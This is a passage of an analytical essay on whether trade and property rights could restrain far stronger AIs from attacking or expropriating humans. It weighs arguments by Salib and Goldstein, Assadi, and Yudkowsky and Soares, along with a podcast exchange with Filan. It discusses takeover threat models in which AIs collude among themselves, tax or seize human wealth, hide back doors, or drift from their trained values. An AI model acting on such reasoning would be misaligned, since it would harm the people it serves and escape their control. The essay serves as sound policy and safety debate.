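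This calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total payoff from trade is only 3,000. Trade yields more than a successful attack only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent. An AI that made thousands of small trades a day might meet this condition, but one that expected to outgrow its human partners soon might not.

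Attacking also remains an equilibrium, because someone who tries to trade with an attacker gets 0. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI does better by trading only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to trade too. The new rights turn the dilemma into a game like the farmers' first one, in which restraint is best if the other side shows it too. Each side still needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, and Salib and Goldstein think the law could serve as the focal point.

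They also cite evidence linking trade to peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and Israelis who were given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can change people's attitudes, but weaker evidence about AIs, because none of these people could have wiped out their trading partners at no risk to themselves.

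Humans must also still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that once AIs had bought the resources they wanted, only human labour could keep trade going. Labour can be worth buying even from someone who is worse at every job. Suppose an AI earns 1,000 an hour designing drugs. It gains by paying a person 5 an hour to sweep the floor, even though it could sweep faster. But if it can run a copy of itself to sweep for 1 an hour, the person can't charge more than 1, which may not be enough to live on.

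Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that might lose a war. They say AIs strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. The newcomer in the valley is that strong, so trade wouldn't restrain it.

### Boundaries that both sides can recognise

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that even AIs that could lose a war might have trouble finding a focal point with humans for limiting the fighting. Armies have sometimes limited their wars by sparing civilians or stopping at a coastline. This works partly because each side has civilians and land to protect. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Many data centres might also be in human cities, where people couldn't attack them without endangering themselves.

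Property has the same difficulty, because an AI that owns nothing gains nothing from the bargain "Leave my things alone and I'll leave yours alone." This is one reason to let AIs own things.

Goldstein also worries that AIs will grow stronger after an agreement. If humans expect the AIs to demand better terms later, they may prefer to fight while they can still win, and AIs that foresee this may strike first. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave less time to adjust the terms.

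One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* advises against any clear dividing line. Which advice is better depends on how strong the humans are. If each side can hurt the other, a border can keep a quarrel from spreading. If humans can't hurt the AIs, a border mainly shows the AIs whom they can rob without alarming other AIs. Goldstein's other suggestion, to give AIs rights within existing countries so that they identify with those countries, would blur the line.

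### Assadi's argument from fear

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that humans could keep their property even if AIs did all the work and humans lived entirely on rent and dividends, provided that AIs had property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi starts from the claim that every complex economy needs secure property. His main example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized crops and suppressed private trade. He said in an interview that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost nearly 60 per cent of their people. The civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks were also taking from people who ran factories and grew food, and those people then had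 less reason to work. Idle humans can't respond to theft by working less, so the example supports Assadi's conclusion only if robbing them would frighten those who do work.

Assadi thinks far stronger AIs would keep human property rights, because property is a focal point that doesn't depend on the owners' strength or on anyone's affection for them. His example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they don't mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, and even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

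In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised several objections with Assadi, including that Alaskans would fight back and that he himself is in much the same position as an Alaskan. Both are plausible reasons for restraint besides the fear of being next, and neither would protect helpless humans from AIs. The example therefore doesn't show how much that fear restrains people by itself.

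Assadi also denies that respect for property is part of human nature. Hunter-gatherers often force a successful hunter to share his kill, through ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. If property depends on circumstances rather than innate feeling, AIs without human feelings could have it too. But the example shows that intelligent beings will go without strong property rights when sharing suits them better.

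The last step is that an AI that owns property would hesitate to set a precedent for expropriation. Suppose an AI owns 100 and could gain 10 by helping to expropriate humans. It should refuse if joining would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than ten percentage points. If it could gain only 1, a rise of more than one point would be enough. But if humans owned most of the world and the AI's share of the spoils would be 300, the risk of losing 100 could never outweigh the gain. On these figures, human property is safest when it is a small part of the total and the AIs already own a lot.

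Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually. The dangerous time would be earlier, when the AIs were already strong enough to take everything but humans still owned most of it.

### Three other rules the AIs might choose

Assadi's argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point. His conditions are meant to rule out the three alternatives he considers. There must be many AIs, progress must be gradual, and the AIs must coordinate imperfectly.

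| Rival rule | What would make it attractive | Why Assadi thinks it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| One AI owns everything | It overtakes the whole world economy very quickly | Progress will probably be too gradual |
| Only AIs with superhuman coordination own things | They can trust one another without relying on property | They will still have secrets and reasons to break promises |
| Only AIs own things | They see humans as the other side | Groups that mix humans and AIs are just as natural, especially if AIs have rights |

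Assadi judges the risk from a single AI using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of AIs that improve their own software. The model depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, improvements speed up. Suppose, for simplicity, that AIs do all the research and work in proportion to their efficiency, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With *r* = 2, the next doubling takes about eight and a half months and the one after that takes six. With *r* = 0.5, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

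Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But developers were also adding chips and data, and they couldn't add them fast enough during a software explosion. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to join the human economy gradually, because they are very good at some tasks and bad at others. He thought the best AIs at the time could solve mathematical olympiad problems but still struggled to book a flight. As long as AIs needed people for tasks they couldn't do themselves, they would earn, save and trade under human law. By the time they no longer needed people, they would have inherited the system and hold wealth that depended on it.

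More recent figures make a long period of this kind look less likely. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If that growth continued, models could do tasks of about 270 hours by late 2027 and 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by late 2028.

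This is slower than what Assadi means by fast progress, such as one AI overtaking the world in three days. But when Filan described a future in which AIs had worked alongside humans for a few decades, Assadi agreed that this was the right picture. METR's figures suggest that, at least in software, this period of working together could be much shorter. The figures don't determine the value of *r*, because developers kept adding chips, and they show little about physical work, where people may stay useful for longer.

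The law may be a bigger obstacle to gradual integration than AIs' abilities are. AIs can't yet own anything. For Assadi's argument to work, they would have to gain rights and build up savings before they could safely take what they wanted. Legislatures might need to act within a few years.

### Why useful AIs might care about useless humans

Filan's main objection is that AIs could distinguish between those who work and those who don't. Even the weakest working AI would be safe, because the others would need it. Only humans would be of no use, so AIs could rob them without making any working AI fear it would be next.

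Assadi replied that any AI may become useless one day. Better models will replace it, and it will then live on its savings, as humans do. A rule that allows robbing the useless is therefore bad for anyone who may become useless. Fast progress strengthens this reply because it makes AIs obsolete sooner.

Filan wondered whether upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete, or whether progress might stop once AIs reached the limits of what matter can do. Assadi answered that people might be upgraded too, and that changing fashions could make even a perfectly designed AI unwanted. Nobody knows whether either is right, but Assadi's view is more plausible for the near future, since new models have regularly replaced old ones.

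But Assadi's answer gives an AI that fears obsolescence a reason to oppose only the rule "only the useful own things". The rule "only AIs own things" would protect that AI even in retirement. His answer works against this second rule only if AIs doubt that ownership would stay open to all AIs once humans were excluded.

### Hens, mice and ice cream

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could easily respect each other's property without respecting ours. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone, without needing to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans. If one of them then robbed a human, the other wouldn't regard it as a thief, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't worry that the farmer will steal his wallet.

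The example is persuasive because everyone already agrees that hens own nothing, so taking their eggs breaks no rule. Humans, however, would start as the recorded owners of land and companies. An AI that had bought a factory would hold it under the same law that protected a human neighbour's factory, so taking the neighbour's factory would break a rule the AI had relied on.

Still, a shared history under one law doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Georgia's settlers respected one another's titles to the land they had taken from the Cherokee. An AI's title to a factory wouldn't necessarily protect human property either. Boston merchants who had bought Indian land needed the Indians to have owned it when they sold it, but could be indifferent to what the Indians owned afterwards. An AI that had bought its factory from humans would be in the same position.

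Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let them make the big decisions by running across a board. They can't say when the human residents would take over, but are confident that it would happen. The example is a good reason to doubt that legal title can protect an owner indefinitely. But mice don't know that they own anything and can't complain if someone takes it. People can understand a bargain and notice a theft, so AIs could deal with them under rules that wouldn't work with mice.

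Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't explain Amazon's corporate structure or its software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Assadi concludes that weaker parties can keep their place in a system as long as they understand its basic rules and were part of it from the start. The comparison shows that property can work between parties with unequal understanding. But Amazon faces courts and police that it can't overpower, so the man's safety doesn't show what Amazon would do without them.

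Filan pressed Assadi about animals. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean pipes. Filan answered that a pig understands, in some sense, that it doesn't want to die. People kill pigs anyway, and aren't deterred by the thought that AIs might one day treat humans the same way.

Assadi first replied that animals don't respect one another's lives. Filan pointed out that this is irrelevant, because the fear of being next depends on what stronger parties will do, not on how weaker ones behave. Assadi's second, better reply was that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan said he thought that even most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians. Worry about setting a bad example seems to be a weak motive when nobody can say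 who will follow it.

AIs might also remove the worry. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or together build a third AI to represent them all. An AI could then check that its partner would rob humans but never another AI. Assadi thinks these methods will work imperfectly. The neural networks inside today's AIs are hard to understand, even for the AIs themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. But the AIs wouldn't need perfect trust. In the earlier example, an AI that could gain 10 would join in if it thought the added risk to its own 100 was below ten percentage points.

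### Who would punish a theft from humans?

By the earlier calculation, an AI that is certain to win holds back only if third parties impose a loss *L* greater than its gain *V*. The law that Hanson relies on, the fear of being next that Assadi describes, and the strike Assadi discusses with Filan are all ways to produce such a loss. Humans are too weak to impose it, so other AIs would have to.

Weaker AIs might refuse to work if the strongest AIs took human property. Filan and Assadi discussed a world in which the strongest AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40 per cent and humans do no work. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, divided in the same proportions, and the strongest AIs could gain 15 a year by taking everything humans own. If all the weaker AIs stopped working, the loss of 40 would outweigh the gain of 15. But if they were only nervous enough to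 demand 10 per cent more pay, that would cost the strongest AIs 4 a year, leaving them with a net gain of 11.

Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs might also rob the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. Both are reasons not to rob the weaker AIs, but neither explains why those AIs would go on strike for humans. The weaker AIs could instead demand a law that protected all AIs and no humans, and the strongest AIs would give up less by accepting it.

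AIs of equal strength might punish one that stole from humans. Filan worried that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5 per cent, of trying to expropriate humans, and that one attempt would make others more likely. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39 per cent. Assadi replied that the others might police any AI that tried, to protect the property system. Having more AIs thus adds both possible thieves and possible police. The outcome depends on whether the other AIs would regard the first theft from a human as a crime against their own system.

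Far stronger AIs would have some reason to keep human property rights if those rights were already in force. If AIs start out under a law that protects everyone, each will expect the others to enforce it, and many of them would have to act together to change it. Schelling's players mostly left the X where it was for much the same reason. Firms that mix humans and AIs, and a wide variety of AIs, would make it even harder to tell who would join a campaign against humans. But once a campaign had begun, the obvious difference between humans and AIs would make it easy for the AIs to take from humans and stop there. The difficulty of changing the law therefore seems to protect humans better than the fear that theft would spread.

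Neither would protect all of what humans own. Assadi thinks a war might end with people keeping only part of their property. He also thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan to press the Cherokee into selling most of their land was economically rational, though he doesn't claim it was just. AIs could similarly vote for a steady tax on human wealth without making one another nervous. Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, and he thinks it might be twice that if they don't.

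A more sweeping objection is that property always rests on power. A title deed is only an entry in a database, and it protects the owner because a state will use force on his behalf. An AI stronger than the state could ignore the deed. This objection holds for a single dominant AI, but not necessarily for many AIs. A state's force depends on soldiers and police who obey partly because they expect others to obey. Many separate AIs could follow a rule for the same reason, though that rule might leave humans out.

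### Obedience by training

AIs might also leave human property alone because companies train their models to follow written specifications for how they should behave. If later, far stronger models still followed instructions to serve their users and obey national law, today's owners might keep what they have simply because nobody had redesigned the economy.

This wouldn't be a convention, because a well-trained AI would respect an owner even if every other AI were stealing, and *L* could be zero. Its restraint would depend on how well the training worked. A model that behaves well as an assistant may behave differently in a situation its training never covered, such as a chance to take over a country. Owners would also be at the mercy of whoever wrote the instructions. A company or government with many obedient AIs could order them to take people's property, and it would then be the powerful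 newcomer. Even an AI that sincerely cared about people might redistribute their wealth more equally.

Filan thinks successful training would make AI property rights mostly unnecessary. Assadi wants companies to profit by making AIs that willingly hand over their wages. Filan said that a company that could train an AI to do that could probably train it to do anything else, including to leave humans alone. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be pointless if training were guaranteed to work forever. But he expects only the first AIs to be easy to train, and thinks the values of later generations will drift. Property rights, rather than training, would then keep humans safe.

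An AI that hands over all its wages to its creators never builds up any property, so it has none to lose when its values change. Assadi suggested a compromise in which a company would be entitled to only part of what its AI earned. The AIs would have to keep enough of their wages, for long enough, to care whether property was secure.
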